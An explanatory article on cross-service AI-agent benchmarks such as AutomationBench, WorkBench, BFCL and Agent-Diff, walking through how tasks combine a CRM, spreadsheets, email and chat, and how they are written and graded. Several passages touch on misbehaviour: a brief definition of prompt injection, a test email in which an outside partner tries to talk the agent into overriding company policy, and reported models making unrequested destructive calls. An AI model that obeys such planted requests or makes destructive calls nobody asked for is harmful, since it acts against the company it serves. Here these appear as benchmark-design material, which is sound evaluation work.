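# Cross-service agent benchmarks: how tasks that combine a CRM, a document store and a chat tool test tool use

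## What a cross-service benchmark is and how it differs from a single-API suite

A cross-service benchmark gives an AI agent a business request that it cannot complete in any single application. The agent works in simulated versions of several applications, such as a customer database, a store of shared documents and a chat tool, and a program then checks the records the agent leaves in each. In a typical task from *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a Zoom meeting overlaps with a Google Calendar event. The agent has to look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the lower-priority meeting as rescheduled in whichever application holds it, and post a summary with both meetings' identifiers to a Slack channel.

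Most earlier tests of tool use are single-API suites, which test calls to isolated functions or to one application at a time. The terms used for single-API and cross-service tests come partly from software engineering and partly from office work.

### Agents, services and tool calls

In an agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it stops. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the harness, passes it the request, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, counts the model and the harness together as the agent. A benchmark score therefore applies to both, and the same model may score differently in another harness.

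A service is one business application with its own data and interface. A customer relationship management system (CRM) is the database in which a company keeps its customers, deals and support cases. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) includes a small CRM with 200 customers, whose entries include contact details, the responsible employee, the date of last contact, a follow-up deadline and free-text notes. A document store, such as Box or Google Drive, holds files and spreadsheets, often including a company's reference data and written rules. A chat tool, such as Slack, holds channels and direct messages between colleagues.

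People use a service through its screens. Software uses it through an application programming interface, or API, which consists of a fixed set of operations called endpoints. The formal description of an endpoint's inputs and outputs is its schema. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, write an API as a function

f : (r, S) → (S′, O)

where r is the request, S the state of the service's records before the call, S′ their state afterwards, and O the output. A search leaves S as it was and returns a list. A request to send a message changes S and may return little more than a confirmation. The agent sees only r and O, so it knows the records only as far as it has asked about them.

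A tool call is one such request by an agent, with its arguments. In an example from WorkBench, a user wants a new task for Sam on a board of the project tracker, and the agent calls

`create_task(name="improve conversion", board="Front End", assigned_to="Sam")`

The service returns an error because it has no board of that name, though it has one called "Front end". The agent repeats the call with the corrected spelling, and the tracker adds the task.

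### What single-API suites test

Single-API suites measure how reliably a model turns a natural-language request into a correct call. The model has to choose a function from a catalogue and fill in its arguments. In harder items, it also has to chain calls, using the output of one as an input for the next.

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines three levels of difficulty, based on what more than 500 users said they wanted from models with tools. At the first level, the model is given descriptions of the available APIs and only has to call them correctly. At the second, it is not given the APIs and has to find one by turning the user's request into keywords for a search function, which returns the single closest match for the model to call. At the third, it receives a compound request and has to plan, search and call several times in a row. Annotators wrote 314 dialogues with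 753 calls to 73 APIs. A predicted call counted as correct if it performed the same database query or change as the annotated call and returned the same result.

The scores are now out of date. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 made 60.24% of the calls correctly, GPT-3.5 made 47.16%, and the older GPT-3 made less than 1%. GPT-4 did better on compound requests (70%) than on those that needed one search and one call (37%), but each level had only 50 dialogues, so their ranking means little. Failed searches accounted for 68% of GPT-4's mistakes, which suggests that finding the tool was already harder than filling in its arguments.

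ToolBench, introduced in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), greatly widened the catalogue of APIs. The team collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and kept 16,464, belonging to 3,451 tools, after discarding those that were unreliable or badly maintained. They then gave ChatGPT the documentation for samples of these APIs and had it write instructions that would need them. Some instructions involve one tool and others involve several. Few tools on the marketplace are related, so random combinations did not produce natural requests. For the multi-tool instructions, the team therefore drew two to five tools from the same category or collection. These requests are broader than single-tool ones, but the tools do not share a company's customers, deals or files.

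Qin and colleagues fixed no reference solution because the marketplace's responses change over time and many call sequences can satisfy one instruction. Instead, ChatGPT judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and it agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time. GPT-4 reached the best average pass rate, 71.1%, with a search procedure that let it abandon one line of calls and try another. Without the procedure, it reached 57.2%. This backtracking is harmless where calls only fetch information, but it cannot undo an action such as sending an email. Styles and colleagues class ToolBench among the benchmarks that test retrieval without actions. With the search procedure, GPT-4 passed 60% of new single-tool instructions and 79.5% of new instructions that combined tools from one category, so extra tools did not make the instructions harder for it. *ToolGate* (2026) describes ToolBench as a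 widely adopted benchmark and source of data.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has become the usual reference for tool calling. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) defines the leaderboard's four basic item types. In a "single" item, the model is given one function and must produce one call. In a "multiple" item, it must choose the right function from several candidates. A "parallel" item requires several calls at once for one request, and a "parallel multiple" item adds the choice among candidates. The leaderboard also has items for which no offered function is suitable, which the model passes by making no call.

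Scoring a basic item does not require a running service. The checker parses the model's answer into an abstract syntax tree, a structure in which the function name and each argument have their own place, and compares the tree with a reference call. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, stress that this method scales to thousands of functions. It is also deterministic, and *Notation Matters* (2026) rates the leaderboard the most reproducible of four benchmarks for that reason. The method can establish that a call has the right form and values, but not how the call would affect stored records.

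Later versions of the leaderboard changed how calls are checked. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes three generations of checks. The first compares the syntax tree, the second executes the call, and the third compares the state that a series of calls leaves behind. The third applies to a multi-turn part with 200 scripted conversations over eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging tool, a ticket system and a trading account. Each conversation has four versions: a base version, one with a missing function, one with a missing parameter and one with a long context. A turn passes if the visible state of every service matches the state that the reference calls produce, and if the results of the reference calls appear among the results the model has obtained.

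Splunk's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning*, an undated overview from a software vendor, ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first on the current version, V4, with 77.47% overall and about 89% on the syntax checks of the "non-live" items, which the Berkeley team wrote itself. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and stronger models have followed, so the top score has probably risen. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from the weighting. Agentic items such as web search and memory make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations 30%, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the documentation of an evaluation toolkit. The non-live items, the "live" items built on user-contributed functions, and the items that test whether a model refrains from calling an unsuitable function count for 10% each.

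Splunk calls single-turn accuracy saturated, which describes the best models better than the field as a whole. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports that 14 models averaged 95.4% when picking one of several functions in the non-live part (only 20 items), and 73.1% on the same kind of choice among users' functions. Still, the ability to form a correct call no longer separates strong models from one another, and it predicts little about longer work. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can be close to perfect on the non-live items and fail the multi-turn ones. The gap was even larger for cross-service tasks in April 2026, when no model that Shepard and Salimans tested completed a tenth of AutomationBench.

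### Three designs that look alike

A benchmark can include many services without ever requiring an agent to combine them. Agent-Diff is the clearest example. It has replicas of Box, Slack, Google Calendar and the project tracker Linear. Pysklo and colleagues describe its tasks as workflows across scheduling, messaging, file management and project management, but each of the 224 tasks belongs to a single service: 48 to Box, 59 to Slack, 57 to Linear and 60 to Calendar. To make each task, they first chose a service and then drew every endpoint from that service's list.

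Such tasks can still be long and intricate. The average one needs at least 5.3 calls and the longest 24. In one Box task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy, read the other and tag it according to its contents. Each step depends on an earlier one, but the agent only has to read and change data in Box.

Two well-known suites of business tasks, τ-bench and CRMArena-Pro, belong in the same group. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and has to follow that company's written policy. The latest version, τ³-bench, makes the agent discover some of its tools from documents, but Shepard and Salimans point out that each task still stays within one application. CRMArena-Pro, which researchers at Salesforce published in 2025, covers sales, customer service and price quotes in a simulated company, for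 both business and consumer customers. Its tasks are demanding and can require an agent to join accounts, orders, support cases and help articles, but these are all tables on one platform, with one way to query them and one set of identifiers.

A task is cross-service when what the agent must do in one service depends on what it finds in another. In a simple example from WorkBench (Styles et al.), if page views on the company's website have fallen by more than 10% in a week, the agent must book a meeting with Sam at the earliest free time the next day. Otherwise, it must email him that traffic was stable. The agent needs data from the analytics service to choose between the calendar and email. Only 210 of WorkBench's 690 tasks need more than one of its five services, so the overall score mostly reflects work in a single service.

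A task is cross-service only if a call to one service depends on a result from another. A request to send a message and cancel an unrelated order uses two services, but its halves could be separate items. This criterion makes the Berkeley multi-turn conversations hard to classify. According to Kovalenko and Redchych's figures, the eight services appear 335 times in 200 conversations, so a good many conversations must involve more than one service. But we can't tell from these totals how often a call to one service needs a result from another.

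The number of services in a benchmark is a poor guide to whether its tasks combine them. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 15 benchmarks and recorded whether each had tasks that cross applications. MCPMark has five applications and no tasks that cross them. MCPUniverse has eleven, but only 10% of its tasks involve more than one. AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, has nine and includes tasks that combine them. The Tool Decathlon has 604 tools in 32 applications, and most of its 108 tasks need several applications. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark set in a simulated software firm, has just four main services, for code, documents, project tracking and chat, and in some of its tasks the agent has to use more than one.

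| Benchmark | Services | Does a single task cross services? | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, single-turn | Separate functions | No | Isolated calls |
| API-Bank | 73 APIs | No | Isolated calls, some in chains |
| ToolBench | 3,451 tools | Several tools, but no shared company records | Isolated calls, some in chains |
| τ-bench | 2 in the original version | No | One service per task |
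| CRMArena-Pro | 1 platform | No | One service per task |
| Agent-Diff | 4 | No | One service per task |
| Berkeley leaderboard, multi-turn | 8 | Some conversations use several; dependence unclear | Mixed |
| WorkBench | 5 | In 210 of 690 tasks | Mixed |
| TheAgentCompany | 4 | In some tasks | Mixed |
| AppWorld | 9 | In many tasks | Cross-service |
| Tool Decathlon | 32 | In most of 108 tasks | Cross-service |
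| AutomationBench | 47 | Yes, by design | Cross-service |

### What changes when a task crosses services

The first difference is where the agent finds the information it needs. In a basic function-calling task, the user's request usually contains the argument values, and the prompt contains the function descriptions. Agent-Diff leaves out identifiers in 147 of its 224 tasks, so the agent has to search for them, but it has only one place to search. In a recruitment task from the Tool Decathlon, the agent must update candidate records from a set of résumés and treat applicants differently if their position is closed. The request does not specify where the status of a position is recorded, so the agent has to work out that it is in the company's Notion workspace and take the expected format from existing entries there.

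Choosing the right tool is also harder in a cross-service benchmark. In the main ToolBench comparison, nearly every model received exactly the APIs that ChatGPT had based the instruction on. The Tool Decathlon loads all the tools of each service a task needs, including irrelevant ones. In AutomationBench, the agent searches about 500 endpoints by keyword. Several services may also hold the same information. For example, a customer's address can be in the CRM, a spreadsheet and an old email. If the agent looks in the wrong place, it may get an outdated address without any error or warning.

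Success must also be defined differently. In WorkBench's example of the misspelt board name, a grader that compares calls with a reference list could fail the agent for its extra call, although the agent read the error, corrected itself and left the tracker exactly as the user wanted. Styles and colleagues and Shepard and Salimans therefore grade the final records. This suits tasks across several services, where many orders of calls lead to the same result. It is also strict, because in AutomationBench a correct calendar entry earns nothing if the chat message is wrong.

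Finally, a call can match its schema, refer to a real record, succeed and still do harm. Styles and colleagues count such side effects separately, for instance an email to the wrong person. The Berkeley multi-turn checker misses many of them. An agent that deletes a file and then recreates it scores the same as one that left the file alone. Kovalenko and Redchych classified 24 of the leaderboard's 128 functions as destructive because they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. When they re-scored 11 open models and counted unrequested destructive calls as failures, the leading model lost 14.5 points. Under the official rules, a model that stops to ask before it deletes something fails the turn, because the scripted user never answers.

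## How one task ties several services together

An agent can do harm without deleting or overwriting anything, for instance by announcing a sale to the wrong team. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* presents a task in which this happens easily. The task requires a CRM, spreadsheets, an email inbox and support records. Zapier, whose staff wrote AutomationBench, sells software that connects business applications.

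### The Meridian task

A user tells the agent that the company has just closed the Meridian Corp Platform Deal. The agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team under the company's routing policy. The user also asks it to confirm the customer's tier in a spreadsheet titled Account Hierarchy, convert currencies if necessary, and check for open support escalations. Tiers classify customers by size, from Enterprise (the largest) through Mid-Market to SMB (small and medium-sized businesses). The request doesn't include the amount, tier, exchange rate or email address, and the agent cannot ask the user for them.

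The agent first has to find the right deal among three with similar names in the CRM: Meridian Corp for €120,000, Meridian Solutions for $150,000 and Meridian Corporation for $95,000. All three are "Platform Deals", but only Meridian Corp matches the user's wording exactly. The agent then sets that deal's stage, the field that shows how far a sale has progressed, to Closed Won.

The amount is in euros, and the notice has to give it in dollars. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates, 1.10 from January 10 and 1.30 from January 25. The newer rate gives

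€120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000

and the older one gives

€120,000 × 1.10 = $132,000.

Major currencies seldom move 18% in 15 days, but the exaggerated gap makes it obvious from the notice which row the agent used. The customer's tier also has two entries, Mid-Market from December 15 and Enterprise from January 12, and again the newer one applies.

An email in the inbox gives the routing policy. Win notices go to executive-team@ for Enterprise customers, vp-sales@ for Mid-Market customers and smb-team@ for SMB customers. If the account has an open escalation of Critical or High priority, support-escalation@ must get a notice too. There is an open Critical case, but it belongs to Meridian Corp's parent account. The rule as Zapier prints it covers escalations on "the account" and does not mention parents, so an agent that reads it literally could check only Meridian Corp. An agent that also checks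 the parent account sends two emails, each with the deal's name, $156,000 and the Enterprise tier.

A program then checks the final records against six assertions. Three require the right deal to be at Closed Won and the two correct emails to exist. The other three forbid win notices to vp-sales@, smb-team@ and a general sales-team@ address. These three are guardrails, which *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) defines as checks that already pass at the start and that the agent must not break. The task counts as solved only if all six assertions hold.

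| Wrong turn | What the agent leaves behind | Failed assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the January 10 exchange rate | Both emails give $132,000 | 2 |
| Uses the December tier | The win notice goes to vp-sales@, and the escalation notice has the wrong tier | 3 |
| Looks for cases only on Meridian Corp's own account | The support team gets no notice | 1 |
| Never finds the routing email and writes to sales-team@ | Neither correct team gets a notice | 3 |
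| Takes a similarly named deal for the right one | The wrong deal is at Closed Won, and the notices describe it | 3, or 4 if the notice goes to smb-team@ |

An agent that uses the December tier can do everything else correctly. It reads a real row, finds the right policy, applies it to "Mid-Market" as written and sends a well-formed email to the address for that tier. Every call is valid and every service returns a normal response. The mistake is in a spreadsheet, but it only becomes visible in the wrong team's mailbox.

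An agent that wrongly picks one of the two similarly named deals has no reason to look up an exchange rate, because both are already in dollars. Meridian Solutions' $150,000 is also close enough to the correct $156,000 that a colleague might not notice the mistake. None of the published assertions covers these two deals, so an agent that marked all three deals as won and sent the right emails would pass.

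### Six kinds of dependency

The simplest dependency is *passing a value*, where a call needs an identifier, an amount or a date that an earlier call returned. The agent needs the identifier from its CRM search to change the deal's stage, and the €120,000 from the same record to compute the dollar amount. Current models have little trouble with this dependency on its own, even when the value crosses services. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the model DeepSeek V4 Pro six times on each of eight AutomationBench tasks. The agent succeeded all six times on a task that only required it to find an email from Veronica Steele and post a summary of the problem to a Slack channel.

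*Matching an entity* means deciding which records in different services describe the same customer, person or event. The services may use different identifiers for it, and names are unreliable substitutes. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which discusses how agents should query company data, recommends that a system stop and ask the user when several customer records match a name, because choosing arbitrarily would be unsafe. An AutomationBench agent cannot ask, so the environment has to contain enough evidence to identify the right record. In the Meridian task, that evidence is the exact spelling of the name. This is a little artificial, since many people would use "Corp" and "Corporation" interchangeably.

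One wrong record can spoil a long series of otherwise correct steps. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to record a client, the company Arcturus Digital, in a CRM and in an accounting system. In the accounting system, Claude Opus 4.6 also filled in the contact person's name, and the system created an individual customer called Elena Vasquez. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to her record. A balance report listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, and the agent took this as confirmation. The grader looked for a customer called Arcturus Digital and found none. That check was worth only one of 33 points, but four later checks worth nine points depended on the same record. Six of the nine models failed to create the company customer.

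*Following a rule* is a dependency in which information in one service determines what the agent should do in another. In the Meridian task, the email about routing determines who receives the notice. Such an email resembles a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in data, hoping an agent will obey it. Shepard and Salimans therefore mention the policy documents in the request, so that the agent has the user's authority to follow them.

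Sometimes the agent has to find a rule that nobody has told it about. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company that agents answer questions about but don't change. One question concerns the service credit, a discount for poor service, that the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The contract in the CRM lists a credit of 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer had opened an urgent support ticket, up to a maximum of 15. The help desk has urgent tickets from December 2023 and from March, May and September 2024. Four months at five points would give 20%, so the credit is capped at 15%. It runs for ten months, from December 2023 until the contract ends in September 2024. The agent has to get the rule from the call service, the ticket dates from the help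 desk and the contract's end date from the CRM.

*Choosing a source* is necessary when two records give different values for the same thing. *KC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on conflicting information, counts it as a failure when an agent acts on an outdated record despite evidence against it. In the Meridian task, the agent only has to compare dates, but choosing the newest record is not a safe general rule. In another AutomationBench task, the agent has to create a task in the project tracker Asana from the latest valid email about a fire drill. The facilities team sent the correct email on January 28. Of two later emails, one contains the words "DRAFT — DO NOT ACTION" and the other "SUPERSEDED", and a policy in a spreadsheet rules out both. Luo and colleagues give an example of a related mistake from DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts, in which the model compared timestamps when it should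 have checked whether one source explicitly replaced the other.

Gruenbaum and colleagues use other kinds of evidence. In one of their questions, two CRMs record different amounts for the same deal, and a field in one CRM marks the other as authoritative. In another, a customer received three renewal offers and signed one. Each offer's price has an expiry date, and only one offer was still valid on the day of signing. Across three questions of this type, 12 agents gave 8 correct answers in 108 attempts. On four questions that depended on a remark in a recorded call, they gave 54 correct answers in 144 attempts. The set is small and covers a single company, but choosing among similar records was clearly harder for these agents. The strongest agents also made relatively few tool calls on the two hardest questions and never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues take this as a sign that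 the agents found a plausible value and stopped.

*Testing a condition* means deciding whether a step should happen. The Meridian agent must write to the support team only if there is a serious open case, and convert the amount only if the deal is not in dollars. Conditions are easy to get wrong when the evidence is in an unexpected place. A search for cases on Meridian Corp's own account misses the Critical case and returns the same result as if no such case existed. An agent therefore has to be sure it has searched in the right places before it skips a step.

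*Keeping writes in agreement* concerns the records and messages the agent creates. Both Meridian notices must give the same deal, amount and tier. Neither email depends on the other, so the email service will accept two notices with different figures. In an expense task from SaaS-Bench, an agent had to approve a claim in a personnel system, enter a matching bill and payment in an accounting system, and record the completed work in a CRM. Claude Opus 4.6 dated the bill March 19 instead of March 20. It noticed the mistake and opened the form to correct it, but it never checked that the correction had taken effect, and it gave the date as March 20 in its closing summary.

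### The task as a graph

Researchers often describe tool use as a graph. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) writes the solution of an item as

G = (C, E)

where C is the set of required calls and E the set of links from the output of one call to the input of another. In the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn items, E is empty, even where an item requires several calls.

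To describe a cross-service task, we can label every call c with its service, s(c). The links that cross services are then

E× = {(a, b) ∈ E : s(a) ≠ s(b)}

and a task is cross-service if E× contains at least one link. For the Meridian task, it helps to draw records and decisions along with the calls. The drawing assumes that the Account Hierarchy spreadsheet, as its title suggests, is where the agent finds the parent account.

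```
CRM: deal record         -- deal identifier -->   CRM: stage Closed Won
CRM: deal record         -- currency, EUR ---->   Sheets: exchange rate
CRM: deal record         -- account name ----->   Sheets: account row
Sheets: account row      -- parent account --->   Support: Critical case

CRM: deal record         -- name, €120,000 --+
Sheets: exchange rate    -- 1.30 ------------+
Sheets: account row      -- Enterprise ------+->  Email: notice to
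Email: routing policy    -- address ---------+    executive-team@

CRM: deal record         -- name, €120,000 --+
Sheets: exchange rate    -- 1.30 ------------+
Sheets: account row      -- Enterprise ------+->  Email: notice to
Email: routing policy    -- address ---------+    support-escalation@
Support: Critical case   -- condition met ---+
```

Ten of the 13 links cross from one service to another. The exceptions are the update within the CRM and the two links from the routing email to the outgoing emails. The graph is wide and fairly shallow. Its longest chain has three links, from the deal to the account row, to the parent's support case and to the escalation notice. Most of the work is combining four or five pieces of information in one message. The order is partly flexible, so an agent may read the routing policy before it opens the CRM, or mark the deal as won before or after it sends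 the notices.

Shi and colleagues had experts review candidate tasks for SaaS-Bench, partly to catch requests that just list unrelated chores. The experts assessed the depth of the dependencies and flagged "parallel tasking" as a common defect. They also flagged tasks that used the CRM as a "dumping ground".

Some links are much easier to overlook than others. *ParaAgent* (2026), which maps dependencies among about 50,000 tools, distinguishes hard links, where a tool needs a value or state that another produces, from soft links, where one tool usually comes before another. Of its 147,503 links, 43,087 are hard. The link from the CRM search to the deal update is hard, because the agent cannot update the deal without the identifier that the search returns. The link from the routing policy to the email is essential to the task, but the email service accepts any address, so an agent can skip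 the policy without receiving an error.

According to the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), agents often fail because they construct the wrong dependency graph, rather than because they choose a wrong tool in isolation. An agent that never looks at the parent account fails this way, since its graph lacks a link. The agent with the outdated tier does not, because it had the right graph and followed every link but took the wrong value from one of the records.

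### What each service contributes

The services in these tasks hold different kinds of information. A CRM mostly holds typed records, in which each field accepts only a certain kind of value. A deal's amount is a number, its stage comes from a fixed list, and an identifier links it to an account. This makes the CRM easy to search and its final state easy to check, but a value chosen from a fixed list can misstate what happened. In a case from Gruenbaum and colleagues, a salesperson chose the loss reason "Timing revisit next year" for an abandoned purchase, but the customer blamed an outage on a recorded call.

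Document stores usually supply the exchange rates, tiers, contact lists and company rules that the agent needs to interpret those records. A spreadsheet may contain several versions of the same entry, and often nothing prevents an agent from reading the wrong one. Written rules are also difficult because the agent has to match their wording to the fields of another service. A rule about "C-level" executives, for example, may depend on a list of email addresses in a calendar.

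Chat and email bring in late information that has not yet reached the official records. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which tests questions about simulated company projects, gives the example of a figure that someone corrects in Slack and by email while the old value remains in the company's Notion pages. An agent that trusts only the official records will repeat the old figure. But a message can also come from someone with no authority to change anything, so an agent that always trusts the latest message will fail too.

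The agent also reports what it has done in chat and email. A correct summary in the wrong channel may expose information to people who should not have it, or leave the responsible team uninformed. Many benchmarks therefore specify forbidden recipients as well as required ones. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) applies the same principle to business tasks in general and lists the intended and prohibited effects of every workflow.

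Agents cannot rely on this division of labour. The Meridian routing policy is in an inbox, although a shared document would be more natural. Shepard and Salimans report that models commonly fail because they make assumptions about where information is, for instance looking in the CRM for something that is in a spreadsheet.

### A scheduling conflict across four services

In the AutomationBench scheduling task, a Zoom meeting overlaps with a Google Calendar event on February 20, 2026 at 2 pm. The task has most of the same dependencies, and its inbox contains a misleading email. The agent marks the lower-priority entry by prefixing its title with "[RESCHEDULED]" and reports in the Slack channel #ops-updates.

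The two entries share no identifier, so the agent has to match them by time. Zoom has two meetings at 14:00, but one already has the prefix, which leaves an external product review. Calendar has an executive strategy session at the same hour. Another calendar event mentions 2 pm in its description but starts at 19:00, so here the agent has to rely on the typed start time instead of the free text.

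The policy in the spreadsheet ranks meetings by four rules:

1. Meetings with a C-level attendee, such as the chief technology officer (CTO), come first.
2. Meetings with the word "PRIORITY" in their agenda or description come next.
3. Meetings with external attendees follow.
4. Internal meetings without any of these features come last.

The first rule applies to the strategy session because the CTO is attending. The third applies to the product review, which has two external registrants and no C-level attendee. The strategy session therefore keeps its slot, and the agent has to rename the Zoom meeting. The result also determines which service the agent writes to, because if the product review had taken priority, the agent would have had to make a change in Calendar instead.

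In the email, an external partner describes the product review as critical and asks the company to move the strategy session. The agent has to ignore the request because the policy allows only internal leadership to amend the rules. The email looks relevant because it arrived the day before the meeting and concerns this exact conflict, and without the policy an agent might well grant the request.

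Finally, the Slack message must identify the winner and the rescheduled meeting and include both identifiers. If the agent accepts the partner's request, it renames the calendar event and reports on Slack that the product review has priority. Both writes are wrong, but they agree with each other, so consistency among an agent's own records is weak evidence of success. A person reading the Slack channel would still probably find the message convincing.

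In this task, the agent uses Slack only to report. Both Slack channels are empty at the start, and the grader checks that #general stays empty. The other guardrails protect the strategy session, the three Zoom meetings that are not part of the conflict, and the calendar event with the misleading description.

### The same calls as single-API items

It is easy to turn the Meridian task into a function-calling item. The prompt could instruct the model to set deal D-1042 to Closed Won and to email executive-team@ that Meridian Corp, an Enterprise customer, has signed for $156,000. With a list of available functions, a model would pass if it produced

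`update_deal(id="D-1042", stage="Closed Won")`

and a `send_email` call with the right recipient and text. In the Berkeley leaderboard's terms, this is a "parallel multiple" item. It tests real skills, and the Meridian agent needs them too. But the person who wrote the prompt has already done the rest of the work.

| Dependency | What the agent does in the Meridian task | What the single-API prompt supplies |
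|---|---|---|
| Passing a value | Finds the deal and reuses its identifier | D-1042 |
| Matching an entity | Distinguishes three similar names and finds the parent account | One unambiguous record |
| Following a rule | Finds the routing email and applies it to the tier | The recipient's address |
| Choosing a source | Selects the newest rate and the newest tier | $156,000 and "Enterprise" |
| Testing a condition | Looks for serious open cases | An instruction to send a second notice, or none |
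| Keeping writes in agreement | Works out the details and repeats them in both emails | Text to copy |

Single-API suites can include some of these dependencies. In a chained item, one function could return an exchange rate and another could use it to convert an amount. This would test whether the model passes a value correctly, but it would test the choice of source only if the first function returned two conflicting rates and the model had to work out which applied. Suites that stay within one service can also test rules and conditions, as τ-bench does with its company policies.

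A task can also span several services and still have most of its dependencies in one place. Luo and colleagues include an AutomationBench task in which the agent compares departmental spending with budgets for the first quarter. It has to add only the approved amendments to the original budgets, find the threshold for serious overruns, and alert the responsible department heads and a finance channel on Slack. The user tells the agent that the spending data, amendments, policy rules and contacts are all worksheets in one budget tracker, so the agent has to leave that service only to send the alerts. DeepSeek V4 Pro still failed all six attempts.

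## How the tasks are written and made harder

The departmental budgets, like the Meridian deal, are fictional. Shepard and Salimans had language models draft AutomationBench's tasks from patterns in the workflows of Zapier's customers. Other teams start from a list of API endpoints, a simulated company's records or logs of agents at work. The choice of source affects what the tasks look like and how far we can trust the scores.

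### Customers' workflows

Shepard and Salimans wanted workflows that were difficult to set up, so they collected ones that came with negative feedback from users of Zapier's agent service. They kept only the structure of each workflow, without personal or confidential data, and grouped the workflows into clusters. For each business domain, they gave the relevant workflows to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 as inspiration for tasks, then revised the results many times for realism, difficulty and variety of services.

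Zapier advertises the benchmark as built on patterns from more than two billion monthly tasks. Clifton (2026) explains in *Introducing AutomationBench* that this data guided the choice of the six domains, such as sales and finance. The workflows themselves came from dissatisfied users, so they are more representative of automation that tends to go wrong than of ordinary office work.

Every task also has to suit automatic grading. The agent gets a single instruction and must change at least one record, and a program must be able to check the result without judging free-form text. If a task requires judgement, for instance about the quality of a sales lead, the agent has to record its decision as a score, a status or a place in a queue. These conditions exclude much office work, such as writing a persuasive proposal.

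Shepard and Salimans then revised the tasks that proved too easy to make them harder. They wanted the smallest models to be able to solve few tasks, and they developed their techniques by experimenting on current models.

### Random sets of endpoints

For Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues choose the length of a task before its content. They pick one of the four services and draw a target number of calls, n, from a truncated exponential distribution:

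Pr[n = k] ∝ e^(−λ(k−1)), k = 1, …, 40

The constant λ determines how quickly long tasks become rare, because each additional call multiplies the probability by e^(−λ). With λ = 0.2, 18% of draws would give a single call and about 2% would give more than 20. The team then draws n endpoints from the chosen service's list, which has 19 entries for Linear and 37 for Google Calendar. Each endpoint is equally likely at each draw, and repeats are possible.

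Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro turns the draw into a request, the service's starting data, and assertions about what must and must not change. Sometimes the team supplies starting data it has already written. Reviewers then check that the task runs and that the agent can find every identifier it needs. They make some requests vaguer by removing identifiers or varying the spelling, and add distractors, which are records an agent might mistake for the right one. Because of these edits, 123 of the 224 tasks have medium or high ambiguity. Tasks average 5.3 calls, slightly more than the team had aimed for, because reviewers rejected trivial proposals.

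Drawing endpoints at random covers the API evenly and lets the team control task length, but real users don't need random sets of operations. In one Calendar task, the agent must create a shared calendar for a stargazing group, plan two events, correct a location, and delete a cancelled rocket-launch viewing from another calendar. The deletion is unrelated to the rest and was probably included because that endpoint was drawn. Drawing endpoints from several services would probably make the problem worse, as with ToolBench's random combinations of tools.

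### A company's own records

Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help You at Work?*, describe EnterpriseBench, a set of 500 tasks in a simulated company. The team, from Fujitsu Research, generates tasks from data about the company's employees:

1. The program picks a department at random, samples an employee profile and retrieves records linked to that employee, such as chats, emails and support tickets.
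2. It selects a goal template, for example "Send an email about scheduling a meeting". The team and its experts based these templates on O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and their tasks.
3. GPT-4o extracts names and other details from the records and splits the goal into subgoals, each with one tool and one data source.
4. The model fills in the details and writes both the request and its correct answer from the same records.
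5. A model checks the result against seven yes-or-no questions, for instance whether the records fully determine the answer. If the task fails, the program rephrases it and tries again.

Vishwakarma and colleagues call this "reverse task synthesis" because the answer is in the data before the question exists. It takes about 80 seconds per task and should prevent most unanswerable questions. However, the loop stops after a fixed number of attempts and returns the latest version even if that version has not passed the check.

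The team therefore also had ten experts try tasks and rate their realism, and kept 80% of the tasks. In a separate test, people taking the agent's role completed 70% of the tasks correctly. They may have failed some because they didn't know the simulated company, but some faulty tasks probably remain.

The templates also limit what the tasks can test. In the benchmark, 65% of tasks are searches, 30% are changes to records, and 5% are requests the agent should refuse. The average task needs three tools. Some tasks cross services, such as creating a code repository and emailing a manager about it, but others need only one lookup, such as answering an employee's question about how much leave they have taken.

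### Recorded sessions and working automations

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on real requests that employees made to an agent. The requests come from sessions at an AI startup with more than 100 employees, recorded from March to May 2026. The team reduced 5,291 candidate tasks to 852. They rejected one that was only a question mark, one that required a transcript they could not recover, and one that depended on a web page that was no longer reachable. They also rejected an order to "automatically deliver" something, because neither they nor the original agent understood it.

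The surviving requests still needed rewriting. In one, an employee who wanted a daily project report had pasted in group-chat messages with timestamps and account codes, and had told the agent to wait for more material. The pipeline condensed these 4,803 characters to 1,859 and added the previous day's report as a template. The rewritten request is easier to use as a test, but it no longer tests whether an agent can make sense of a messy request.

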